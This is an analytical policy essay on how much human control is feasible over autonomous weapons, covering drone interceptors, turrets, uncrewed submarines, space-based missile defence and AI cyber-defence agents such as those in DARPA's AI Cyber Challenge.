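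Russia launched about 2,800 Shaheds in 2023 and more than 41,500 in the first seven months of 2026, according to a Ukrainian analyst writing for Defence24. The analyst also says that interceptors destroyed over 33,000 hostile drones in March 2026. In November 2025, the Ukrainian commander responsible said they had destroyed 1,100 attack drones since the start of September, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Interceptor drones destroy more than 150 enemy attack UAVs since early November*. The two interception figures aren't directly comparable, because the later one covers all types of drone.

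Most interception rates come from Ukraine's General Staff, which has an interest in reporting good results. No outsider has checked the figures, but they are specific and some are unflattering.

| Targets and period | Share stopped | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller-driven Shaheds, October 2026 | 89% | General Staff count over a whole month |
| Jet-powered Shaheds, October 2026 | 66% | General Staff count over a whole month |
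| Jet-powered Shaheds, 22–28 November 2026 | 77% of 1,126 | General Staff count, one week only |
| Other long-range drones, 22–28 November 2026 | 91% | General Staff count, one week only; includes decoys and jammed drones |
| Lancets and Molniyas at the front, 29 October – 4 November 2026 | 91% of 7,947 | General Staff count, one week only |
| Conventional attack drones, November 2026 | 95–99% | One expert on television, partly about a single night |

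The October figures are in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026), and those for late November are in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. The expert's claim is in UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones*. The October totals (4,859 drones destroyed out of 6,473) imply that about 60 per cent of the Shaheds launched that month had jet engines.

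None of these rates shows how much autonomy contributed, because they combine fighter aircraft, missiles, guns, jamming and interceptors. The only figure for interceptors alone against jet drones is Defence24's 10 per cent, or "roughly 300" drones. That could mean that one launch in ten succeeded or that interceptors stopped one jet drone in ten. The second reading fits better, since Russia was making about 3,000 jet drones a month.

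These volumes alone do not make human approval impractical. At 8 seconds each, one person could approve all the interceptions claimed for March 2026 in less than two and a half hours a day. But attacks come in waves, which makes approval harder. In the earlier example, a radar range of 20 kilometres allowed two minutes. One person could approve 15 launches in that time, and six people could cover a wave of 80 drones. Flying 80 interceptors by hand would take 80 pilots, so automating the flight saves far more people than automating the approval.

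### Gun turrets

The case for automatic fire is stronger for guns. A bullet averaging 700 metres a second takes 1.4 seconds to travel a kilometre. In that time a propeller-driven Shahed moves 71 metres and a jet drone at 400 kilometres an hour moves 159, so the gunner has to aim that far ahead. A turret that measures distance and speed can calculate that lead and keep correcting it while a person still controls the trigger.

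At 400 kilometres an hour, a drone crosses the last kilometre in nine seconds, enough time for an operator to approve one target. If three arrive together, the turret must either choose among them itself or let some through. The operator can instead authorise it to fire at any drone that enters a set sector of the sky for a few minutes, as a ship's crew does with Phalanx. That makes the turret an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon's directive exempts some such weapons for local defence from its senior review.

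Automatic fire does not help when the target is out of range. Centrum.cz reports that jet drones flying at 4 to 7 kilometres are beyond ground-based guns. But according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*, mobile groups have shot some down with machine guns and shoulder-fired missiles, so some evidently fly lower. Ukraine is also using more capable gun systems such as Gepard, Skynex and Terrahawk Paladin.

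### The autonomy ratchet

Many people who doubt that any limit on autonomous weapons can last rely on an argument that one can call the autonomy ratchet. It has four premises:

1. An attacker who becomes faster, more numerous or harder to jam makes some human step in the defence too slow.
2. The defender's best answer is to give that step to a machine.
3. The improved defence pushes the attacker towards more autonomy in turn.
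4. Neither side takes a step back, because doing so would mean losing engagements.

If all four hold, each round removes more human decisions until none are left. The record so far supports the argument only in part.

| What changed | The answer | Did the answer add autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming cut the links to strike drones | Lock-on guidance and fibre-optic cables | Lock-on did, the cable did not |
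| Defenders could not jam fibre-optic drones | Guns, barriers and interceptors | Not necessarily |
| Russia launched more Shaheds than Ukraine had missiles for | Cheap interceptor drones | Little at first; by 2026 software did most of the flying |
| Jamming brought down interceptors | Links on several frequencies, navigation without satellites, software that continues alone | Partly |
| Russia added jet engines | Fighter aircraft, guns, faster interceptors | Mostly not |
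| Iraq fired ballistic missiles in 1991 | Patriot's automatic mode | Yes, and the Air Force restricted it in 2003 |

Premise 1 holds up well. Premise 2 often fails because the defender can also gain speed, height or earlier warning. By August 2026, Ukraine was testing four new interceptors against jet drones (Militarnyi, 2026, *Ukraine Tests Four Interceptors to Counter Jet-Powered Geran Drones*). One Ukrainian design gains speed by diving from above (Udinmwen, 2026, *Ukraine reveals explosive falcon-like UAV that takes out Russian drones*). Another has a turbojet engine and flies home if it misses (TechRadar, *A Ukrainian aircraft is now hunting Russian kamikaze drones with jet power*). These designs may well carry more software too, but their main advantage is how they fly.

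Premise 3 is weaker still. Russia changed its drones in response to interceptors, and the most visible change was a jet engine. A Shahed that flies to fixed coordinates can be hard to catch without making any choices of its own. The V2U, whose later versions had no modem, fits the premise better, but it is a response to the loss of radio links rather than to better interception.

The Patriot case contradicts premise 4, at least for a time. The Air Force removed the batteries' authority to fire after two fatal errors, when few enemy missiles remained. The Army kept the automatic mode in the system. Hawley himself thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles would require heavy automation, because operators who supervised too closely would be overwhelmed, so the reversal probably would not survive such an attack. This record also has no case of an army returning to manual steering once software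 could steer reliably.

A narrower version of the ratchet therefore fits the evidence. Armies add automatic functions and rarely remove them, but how much they use them depends on the threat and on how much harm a mistake would do. There is a precedent for limiting when a crew may switch on an automatic mode, but a ban on building the mode would have to overcome the fear of a sudden large attack. Missile defence from orbit raises the same fear and leaves even less time to decide.

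### Machines as targets and people as targets

A defence against drones is easier to justify than a weapon that targets people. It destroys a machine, it acts only when something approaches, and a delay can kill the people it protects. The sky is also less cluttered than a road. Ukraine has kept its airspace closed to airliners since the invasion, so an object flying towards a city at night is much more likely to be a valid target than a van near the front.

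But air defences can also hit aircraft with people aboard. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines the Patriot shootdowns and three airliners that air defences destroyed in 1988, 2014 and 2020. Ukraine's F-16s, Mirages and MiG-29s hunt the same drones as its interceptors and guns, so an automatic defence there needs reliable information about which aircraft are friendly, which Patriot lacked.

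Much of the hardware could also be used to attack people. An interceptor and an FPV strike drone have a similar frame, camera, computer and explosive charge, and WIY Drones makes both. A turret that can hit a drone moving at 50 metres a second can easily follow a person on foot. Pursuit software transfers with modest changes, since it keeps any object centred in the picture.

Recognition software transfers less well from drones to people. A soldier among trees is harder to pick out than a drone against an empty sky, so engineers would need new training pictures, and the software would make the same kinds of errors as search drones. But a defender who did not care whom the weapon hit could skip that work and let a turret fire at anything that moves.

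A rule that exempts defensive weapons would therefore have to specify what they may shoot at, not just how they look. It could allow automatic fire only at objects more than 50 metres above the ground and moving faster than 100 kilometres an hour. That would cover Shaheds in cruise and exclude anyone on foot or in a car. It would not prevent an error like the shooting down of the Tornado, and it would leave out the small drones that hover or fly close to the ground, which front-line troops most want protection from. Inspectors would also have trouble verifying compliance, because the limits would be two numbers in the software.

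None of these defences needs a general AI system. Phalanx and Patriot worked in automatic mode long before language models existed, and interceptors need radar data, a tracker and a small recognition network. A limit on systems that are both autonomous and general would still allow them, but a limit on all autonomy would forbid Phalanx in the automatic mode that navies consider essential.

### The Pentagon's counter-drone memo

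American policy has recently tried to shorten a longer delay, the weeks or months it takes to approve equipment. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone systems, which the Pentagon released that Friday. According to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), it requires officials to treat delay in handling requests as an operational risk.

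The memo sets deadlines and procedures for four kinds of approval:

- Permission to connect tested systems to military networks should take days or weeks instead of months, under a single process for the whole department.
- The chief information officer has to recommend faster ways to assign radio frequencies.
- The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.
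- Lawyers should finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within about 10 days of receiving the information they need.

ExecutiveGov reports that anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone office. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. If tests suggest low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals while the paperwork continues.

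The memo does not give weapons more freedom to fire. According to the department's release, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, existing rules on operational use stay in force, and the memo does not authorise breaking the law or compromising safety.

Hegseth's corrected counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, tells officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. A footnote describes the correction as the removal of references to a deputy general counsel for the unmanned systems programmes. Legal reviews now go to the department's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser, and the corrected copy omits a line about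 coordinating fielding reviews with the deputy's help. The correction changes who handles the legal work and does not affect autonomy.

The memo could still affect autonomy indirectly. It calls for a written justification from officials who refuse approval, but published accounts mention no comparable demand on those who approve, so blocking a turret's software takes more explanation than allowing it. Faster review is reasonable when soldiers lack protection against drones, and the rule against repeating safety reviews applies only to the same configuration and use. The Patriot shootdowns show why that condition is important, since the Army had carried over an automatic mode from a system designed for different airspace conditions. Much will depend on whether reviewers treat a software update that lets a turret fire without approval as a material change.

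## Weapons under water and in space, beyond continuous control

Jamming takes effort by an enemy, and a better radio or a cable can sometimes overcome it. Seawater blocks radio, and a weapon in orbit may be thousands of kilometres from its operator. If physics alone made continuous control impossible in these places, a limit that required it would in effect ban the weapons.

### What seawater does to a link

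Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. A wave's strength falls to 37 per cent over a distance called the skin depth, which in seawater is about 250/√*f* metres, where *f* is the frequency in hertz. The skin depth is 25 centimetres at 1 megahertz, 1.8 metres at 20 kilohertz and 25 metres at 100 hertz. *CDMA for Underwater Acoustic Communication* (2021) notes that frequencies as low as 100 hertz need very large antennas and high transmission power, and that even the very-low-frequency band, which is higher, carries only slow text. A shore station can therefore send short messages to a submarine near the surface, but the submarine has no room for an antenna that could reply the same way.

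Light works better over short distances. Optical links carry gigabits per second over 50 to 100 metres, according to *A Survey of Rate-optimal Power Domain NOMA with Enabling Technologies* (2019). Beyond that only sound works, and it travels at about 1,500 metres a second, roughly 200,000 times slower than radio in air.

An uncrewed submarine 30 kilometres from the ship that controls it waits 40 seconds for an answer to a question, even if the operator replies at once, because the signal takes 20 seconds each way. Sending a picture takes longer still. The table shows how long a 50-kilobyte image, about the size of a small photograph, takes to transmit, not counting the signal's travel time.

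| Link | Range | Data rate | Time to send the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical | 50–100 m | About 1 gigabit/s | Under a thousandth of a second |
| Sound, between smartphones | 30 m | 100–1,800 bits/s | 4 to 67 minutes |
| Sound, between smartphones | 100 m | 10–20 bits/s | 6 to 11 hours |
| Sound, purpose-built modems | 5–100 km | About 10,000 bits/s | 40 seconds |
| Sound, purpose-built modems | Over 100 km | 1,000 bits/s at most | At least 7 minutes |

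The smartphone figures are measurements from *Underwater Messaging Using Mobile Devices* (Chen, Chan and Gollakota, 2022), which tested what ordinary phones could do with software alone. The modem figures are typical values from *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024). They look optimistic at the longest ranges, because *A Survey on Underwater Acoustic Sensor Networks* (2017) gives a usable bandwidth of only 2 to 5 kilohertz at 10 to 100 kilometres. Claude Shannon's formula for channel capacity is bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal/noise), so 10,000 bits a second requires a signal 3 times as strong as the noise with 5 kilohertz, but 31 times as strong with 2 kilohertz. That would be hard to achieve with a quiet modem far from its receiver.

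These delays rule out steering, and *Underwater Optical Wireless Communications, Networking, and Localization* (2018) concludes the same about real-time control by sound in general. An operator 30 kilometres away would still have time to approve an attack, and even to call it off. A ship at 20 knots moves about 400 metres in 40 seconds, and a torpedo at 40 knots needs about four minutes to run 5 kilometres. Air defence crews often have less time than that.

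The greater obstacle is that transmitting sound reveals the sender's position. A submarine survives mainly because nobody knows where it is, and a modem that can be understood 30 kilometres away can be heard by any comparable hydrophone within that range, an area of 2,800 square kilometres. Receiving a message makes no noise, so a shore station can order a submerged vehicle to stop without exposing it, provided the vehicle is near enough to the surface to receive the order. The operator would be able to veto an attack but would not know its target, which is much less control than being on the loop.

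Crewed submarines also keep people in control under water. The commander is on board, and many of the torpedoes trail a wire through which the crew can steer them or call them off. Only remote operators lose contact, so the problem is limited to uncrewed submarines and mines.

### What uncrewed submarines carry

Several navies are building large uncrewed submarines, including the US Navy's Orca and Australia's Ghost Shark, which Anduril developed with Australian government scientists. An early test vehicle for the Australian programme could run autonomously for up to 10 days, according to The Drive's *This Is Australia's New 'Ghost Shark' Unmanned Combat Submarine*. Popular Science's *Australia's stealthy military drone sub will be called Ghost Shark* pointed out in 2022 that a vehicle that only found targets for other weapons would avoid the question of a machine making a lethal decision.

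Australia's defence ministry announced in October 2026 that Ghost Shark will carry up to 12 sea mines, Anduril's Altius drones or equipment for special forces, according to CNA's *Australia's new 'Ghost Shark' submarines to carry aerial drones, sea mines*. The navy received its first vehicle in January and expects dozens, N1's *Otkrivene tri dosad čuvane tajne* reports, and in October the submarines took part in exercises with the United States and Britain off southern California.

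None of these loads requires the submarine to choose a target. Special forces only need to be delivered. The Altius flies once it leaves the water, so an operator could approve its strike by radio, as in any other drone attack. However, the link might have to run thousands of kilometres by satellite, and an enemy could jam it. With mines, people choose where the vehicle lays them, and each mine later reacts to whatever passes. Most of the autonomy in a minelaying mission is navigation, which hardly anyone proposes to ban. The attack is triggered by the mine, a type of weapon navies have used for well over a century.

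### The mine that fires a torpedo

An ordinary mine explodes when a ship touches or passes it. The American CAPTOR (short for "encapsulated torpedo"), in service from 1979 to 2001, held a Mark 46 torpedo. Aircraft, ships or submarines moored it in deep water, where it listened for submarines. When its sensors detected one, it released the torpedo, which searched for the submarine with its own sonar and attacked it. Once the mine was laid, no person took part in this process, and the mine sent no request for approval.

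CAPTOR relied on acoustic signatures, the patterns of sound that a vessel's machinery and propeller make. A five-bladed propeller that turns twice a second, for example, produces a tone at 10 hertz. Recognising a submarine is a narrow task, closer to the Harpy's search for radars than to telling an army van from a civilian one, because almost no civilians travel by submarine. A more likely mistake would be attacking a friendly or neutral submarine, which could start a war with a state that had stayed out of the conflict.

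CAPTOR functioned as an autonomous weapon long before the term was common, though the Pentagon's directive excludes mines. Unlike a search drone, it could not leave its mooring. Its torpedo could reach at most 7.3 kilometres, so each mine threatened at most about 167 square kilometres around a spot that people had chosen.

The United States has planned a successor, Hammerhead, that also holds a torpedo. Orca, an uncrewed vehicle, would lay it and could carry it into waters too dangerous for a crew. Neither machine would need to plan anything to do this.

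### Pre-delegation step by step

An uncrewed submarine with its own torpedoes would be less confined than a mine, so its commanders would have to set the boundaries in its orders. Suppose a navy wants to close a strait to enemy warships. The orders would contain roughly the following:

1. **Area.** Commanders mark a box on the chart, with depth limits, and leave out neutral waters and the patrol areas of their own submarines.
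2. **Time.** Permission to fire begins and ends at set hours. Afterwards the vehicle may move and listen, but its software locks the torpedoes.
3. **Target class.** Engineers load the signatures of the enemy's warships and a confidence threshold. The vehicle ignores everything else.
4. **Abort rules.** The vehicle must hold fire if, for instance, it is unsure of its position, another vessel is close to the target or the signature stops matching.
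5. **Reporting.** At fixed intervals the vehicle comes up, raises an antenna, sends its log and collects new orders. If it misses a report, its permission lapses.
6. **Execution.** Between reports, the software decides whether a contact fits the orders and fires if it does.

An operator can authorise an attack on a particular ship, rather than on a class of targets, only if the attack follows quickly. If the vehicle reports every 12 hours, a ship at 15 knots can travel 333 kilometres between reports, so permission to sink that ship would usually be out of date before the vehicle found it again. More frequent reports would give the operator fresher information, but each one risks exposing the vehicle, because radar can detect an antenna above the surface.

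The risk of a mistaken attack depends as much on how long the permission lasts as on how accurate the classifier is. If 40 merchant ships a day pass through the permitted area and the software mistakes one in 1,000 for a warship, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 4 per cent in a day and 33 per cent in ten days. Requiring commanders to renew the permission daily reduces the ten-day risk only if they withdraw it after an error, when traffic increases or when the war ends. A vehicle with a month's permission and no contact could sink a ship three weeks into a ceasefire.

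International law has applied this idea to simpler weapons for more than a century. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine contact mines forbids unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control. States must do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time. The treaty does not require anyone to approve each explosion, but it limits how long a mine can act without supervision.

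### Light delay and coverage gaps in orbit

In space, radio works well and signal delays are short. Geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator, are 35,800 kilometres up, so a signal takes about a quarter of a second to get there and back. A round trip to the Moon takes 2.6 seconds. That delay would make it awkward to drive a vehicle on the Moon, but no one needs to fire a weapon there that quickly.

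Coverage is more of a problem. A satellite 500 kilometres up circles the Earth in about 94 minutes, and one ground station can communicate with it for at most 11 or 12 of them. An operator with a single station would therefore have to delegate decisions in advance, as a submariner does. More stations shorten the gaps, and a relay satellite in geostationary orbit can pass on a question and its answer in about half a second. No comparable remedy exists under water. An enemy can still jam the links in orbit or attack the relays, much as on land.

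Time pressure also depends on the target, and missiles leave far less time for a decision than satellites do. Secretary of the Air Force Troy Meink said in September 2026 that the United States has space control weapons in orbit (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*). If these weapons are meant for other satellites, their operators can usually predict a target's path hours ahead, so neither distance nor speed forces them to leave the decision to a machine.

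### A few minutes of powered flight

A ballistic missile is easiest to see during its boost phase, when its engines are still burning and it has not yet released warheads or decoys. The boost phase lasts 60 to 300 seconds, according to a 2012 National Academies study. Interceptors on land or at sea are often too far away to reach the missile in time, so the United States wants some in orbit. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) calculates the timing for two North Korean missiles.

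| Seconds after launch | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | About 30 | About 45 |
| Computers can aim an interceptor | 45 | 65 |
| Latest useful interception | About 145 | About 260 |
| Time left for the interceptor's flight | 100 | 195 |
| The same, if a person takes 30 seconds to decide | 70 | 165 |

These deadlines are for defending the whole continental United States. The society uses "decision time" to mean extra seconds for checking whether the object is really an intercontinental missile, a different missile or a trick. Its calculations mostly assume no decision time and a defence that fires "almost automatically". For an interceptor that reaches 5 kilometres a second, allowing 30 seconds of decision time cuts the distance from which it could reach its target by 120 to 135 kilometres.

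In orbit, allowing time for a human decision requires more satellites. Interceptors in low orbit keep moving, so at any moment nearly all of them are over the wrong part of the world. Breaking Defense (2026) calls this the "absentee ratio". APS estimates that, with no decision time, defending against one Hwasong-15 takes at least 400 interceptors and defending against one Hwasong-18 takes at least 1,600. If an interceptor's reach is proportional to its flight time, the area it can cover is proportional to the square of that time. On that assumption, giving a person thirty seconds to decide would raise the 400 to about 560 and the 1,600 to about 3,300. The true increase would be larger, because an interceptor spends the first part of its flight getting up to speed.

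A human decision is therefore physically possible here but expensive. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that engaging ten missiles launched almost together would take 7,800 satellites and about $720 billion over 20 years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. If each missile needs two shots, about 20 of the satellites, or one in 390, would have to be in range at the right moment. The office lists how quickly interceptors can be launched among the main factors that determine the number of satellites, as quoted in The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, and that speed depends partly on decision time.

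Errors would be serious, because interceptors aimed at a North Korean missile would mostly have to hit it over China, and those that missed would come down in China or Russia, according to APS. The defence could not correct a miss, since too little time would remain for a second shot, according to Physics Today's account of an earlier APS study. But automation could also give a commander more time to decide. APS thinks that better sensors and machine learning might estimate a missile's path sooner, though nobody has measured by how much.

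### Who would release Golden Dome's interceptors

Golden Dome is the missile shield that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. In *Space Force's Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability*, the U.S. Space Force lists 12 companies with agreements worth up to $3.2 billion for orbital interceptors, and promises an initial capability in 2028. The plans cover the boost phase and later parts of a missile's flight. A final test against a missile in flight is due in 2029 and purchases could start in 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, will not ask for production until the interceptors have proved effective, scalable and affordable, Defense Daily reports.

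Officials have described human control in different ways. Guetlein said in September 2026 that the command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards more automation as the threat accelerates. Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the American-Canadian air defence command, wants an automated network that responds in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, went further, telling Sherman (2025) in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* that command must be fully autonomous.

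Guetlein's formula is weak against a surprise attack, which begins in peacetime. Golden Dome's first stage, due by 2028, is meant to deter a sudden strike on America's leaders or a small attack by a rogue state, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. If people still had to approve every shot, a boost-phase layer would work worst against the surprise attack it was built to stop. The first stage avoids this problem for now because it relies mostly on weapons the Pentagon already owns, which attack later in a missile's flight. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, so a person has minutes to decide.

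Gopalaswamy and Dant, who work in the defence industry and support the programme, ask who decides that the threat has accelerated and what happens if an enemy learns what triggers the change. They want the rules written and rehearsed in advance, and they cite Israel as a model, where a radar detection can set off a public warning in seconds without human involvement. A false alarm there sends people to shelters for a while, but a false interception could send a weapon into Chinese airspace. The Israeli record therefore shows that such rules can be fast, but it provides little evidence of how safe they would be.

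An order to intercept missiles in the boost phase would be much like a submarine's. It could cover launches from named regions for a set number of hours during a declared crisis, and exclude announced space launches and any trajectory that does not lead to defended territory. These rules could prevent foreseeable mistakes, such as firing on a crewed rocket, but only if the computers could determine within the first minute of flight where the rocket was going.

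### Can an order given in advance count as direction?

Of the two environments, only water prevents continuous control, and mainly for vehicles that must stay hidden. In orbit, a state that can afford enough relays can keep a person in contact with its weapons.

A limit on systems that are both autonomous and general would still allow pre-delegation, because recognising a propeller or predicting a trajectory takes only narrow software. CAPTOR managed with 1970s electronics. The best argument that navies will want more than narrow software is that a vehicle out of contact for weeks will meet things its planners did not foresee, such as a fishing net, a failed motor or a new minefield. A general agent might cope with these better, but designers could limit it to navigation and leave the torpedoes to fixed rules, since a submarine can simply hold fire when something unexpected happens. Missile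 defence has no such safe default, because holding fire may mean losing a city.

A limit on all autonomy is harder to reconcile with pre-delegation. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a commander who chooses only an area and a type of ship has not selected a target, though defenders of pre-delegation can argue that a person still directed the attack, only earlier. The machine has little to decide if its orders allow it to attack for a few hours in an area containing only enemy submarines, but nearly everything if they allow it to attack for a month in a busy strait. To permit the first order and forbid the second, a limit would have to set maximum areas and durations, and inspectors could not see either setting from outside the hull.

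If a human had to approve every shot, navies would have to give up uncrewed torpedo carriers and any mine that triggers itself, while crewed submarines could operate as they do now. Missile defence forces would have to buy many more interceptors or give up intercepting missiles in the boost phase. Guetlein has already told Congress that he would give up boost-phase interception because of its cost, since there are other ways to stop a missile (DefenseScoop, 2026).

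## Cyber attack and defence at machine speed

A drone can find a tank with a small vision model because tanks look much the same from one week to the next, but computer networks change, and each has its own mixture of programs, settings and old mistakes. An analyst who investigates a suspicious login has to read the logs, form a guess, check it on other machines and start again if it was wrong. Software that takes over this work must be able to read, write code and plan. The best candidates are AI agents built on general language models, the kind office workers use to draft letters.

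Such an agent is both autonomous and general, so even the milder tool-only limit would forbid it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover it. Inspectors would have only software to examine, and the same model can search a program for flaws to repair or exploit.

### A ladder of defensive autonomy

Defensive software ranges from tools that warn an analyst to tools that access somebody else's computer.

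| Rung | What the software does | What a mistake does | Who authorises it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Warns an analyst | Wastes time and buries real alarms among false ones | Nobody has to; the analyst decides what to do |
| Isolate a machine | Cuts one computer off from the network | Stops someone's work, perhaps on a hospital ward or in a command post | The network's owner, often through a rule set in advance |
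| Block traffic | Refuses connections from an address or of a certain type | Cuts off legitimate users | The network's owner, usually through a rule set in advance |
| Write and install a patch | Changes a program to remove a flaw | Breaks the program, or leaves the flaw open while everyone thinks it is closed | The program's maintainers accept the change and the network's owner installs it |
| Act in someone else's network | Disables or deletes something on a computer the defender does not own | Harms a bystander or provokes another state | Courts and governments; companies generally may not do it |

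If a machine is wrongly isolated or blocked, its owner can usually reconnect it within minutes. A bad patch is harder to undo, especially if it stops computers from starting. In July 2024 a faulty update to the security company CrowdStrike's software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker or AI agent involved.

Entering other people's computers to stop an attack differs from other forms of cyber defence in law as well as in risk. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation, with no exception for a victim who retaliates. Governments can get permission. In 2021 the FBI obtained a court warrant to delete malicious software from hundreds of privately owned servers in the United States whose owners had not removed it.

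An army owns its networks, so it can authorise the first four rungs of the ladder itself. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board in Army Cyber Command, the Army's part of US Cyber Command, decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised. According to the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future*, the board is responsible for ensuring ethics, compliance and effective use. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who commands Army Cyber Command, has not settled how far up the ladder agents may go. He thinks the question will be whether people are "ready to let the agent actually take action", according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*.

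### How fast intruders and defenders are

Intruders often get in through an unimportant machine, so it matters how long they take to reach a second one. CrowdStrike calls this breakout time. For criminal groups in 2024, it reported an average of 48 minutes and a fastest case of 51 seconds. These figures are rough and may overstate the threat, because the company sells software to stop such intrusions and counts only the ones it saw.

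Isolating the first machine contains the intrusion if

detection time + decision time + action time < breakout time

Suppose the software detects an intruder after 10 minutes, an analyst takes 20 minutes to investigate and approve a response, and cutting off the machine takes one minute. The total is 31 minutes, which is fast enough to stop the average intruder. The fastest intruder is too quick for the analyst, and also for any software that takes 10 minutes to detect it.

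Patching is much slower. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, found that when attackers first exploited a flaw after its patch was available, they took five days on average in 2023, down from 32 in 2021–22. Verizon, which also sells security services, estimated in 2024 that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on the US government's list of those under active attack. A 2021 federal order gave American civilian agencies two weeks, by default, to fix recent flaws on that list. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Nobody has shown that many organisations can follow this advice.

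If attackers need five days to exploit a flaw and defenders need 55 to patch it, attackers can use it for about seven weeks. Deciding within one second, rather than 20 minutes, to isolate a machine does not shorten that period.

The rate of false alarms limits how much software can safely do at high speed. Suppose a network produces a million events a day, ten of them malicious, and the software catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. It would raise nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day. If it isolated a machine at every alarm, 99 per cent of the isolations would be mistakes. If analysts spent 20 minutes on each alarm, the network would need 42 of them working eight-hour shifts. According to The Vanguard USA, Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, has said that the Army's monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity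 with a success rate of roughly 90 per cent. Without the rate of false alarms, that figure is not enough to judge whether an agent could safely act on what the platform finds.

### Patching without people: the AI Cyber Challenge

The best experiment on the fourth rung is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed it using the organisers' database and the teams' code. Some of these researchers had worked on the winning entry, but two experts cross-checked the judgements about patches.

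Each team built a system that searches programs for flaws and repairs them. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that teams could not intervene once they had installed their systems on the competition's servers. For about 143 hours, the organisers sent the systems real open-source programs, many important to infrastructure or health care, in which they had planted 63 flaws. Most of the flaws were newly written, so that language models could not have seen them in training. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. A system earned up to two points for an input that proved a flaw was real and up to six for a patch, and lost points for lateness and inaccuracy.

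DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They submitted patches after 45 minutes on average, at a cost of about $152 per task. DARPA says they patched 68 per cent of the flaws they found, but 43 is 68 per cent of all 63 flaws and 80 per cent of the 54 found. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found only 37 per cent of the planted flaws. These results are pooled, so an organisation running a single system would have done worse.

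The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at first, six in programs written in C and 12 in Java. CyberScoop reported that the systems patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and found that the systems had patched 12 of them.

Reliability separated the teams more than skill did. Team Atlanta won with 393 points to the runner-up's 219, largely because its system kept working to the end. Two strong rivals did worse after a phase that included a program whose compiled files took up about a terabyte. The last-placed system's central scheduler ran out of memory, and after that the system only submitted proofs of a single flaw, more than 1,200 of them. Zhang and colleagues also showed that the task was not extremely hard, since a standard testing technique that used no language model found 34 of the 63 planted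 flaws.

Incorrect patches are a bigger obstacle to letting software install its own repairs. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two general coding agents. Experts read every patch that passed the automatic tests and found that 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other were wrong. Some stopped a crash without removing its cause. One made an image library produce incorrect colours at the edges, and another introduced a memory leak. The more accurate competition systems still got 16 to 21 per cent of their patches wrong, so an organisation that installed all their patches without review would install faulty ones that its tests had not caught. The final did not require systems to install anything on computers that people depended on.

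The systems were also hard for others to adopt. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found that all seven were largely unusable outside their own teams because each depended on competition servers that no longer existed. They moved the winning system to an ordinary setup and used it to find ten previously unknown flaws in eight open-source projects, three of them severe.

These systems varied a good deal in how much general AI they used. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) reports that entrants in DARPA's earlier contest, which ended in 2016, patched programs automatically with rigid, hand-built procedures and no language models. In 2025 the third-placed team, Theori, relied mainly on language models, and its leader said the system would still work without its other parts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Trail of Bits, in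 second place, used mid-priced models only where conventional tools fell short. Theori finished fewer than nine points behind it and would have placed second without the 16 points it lost to inaccurate submissions.

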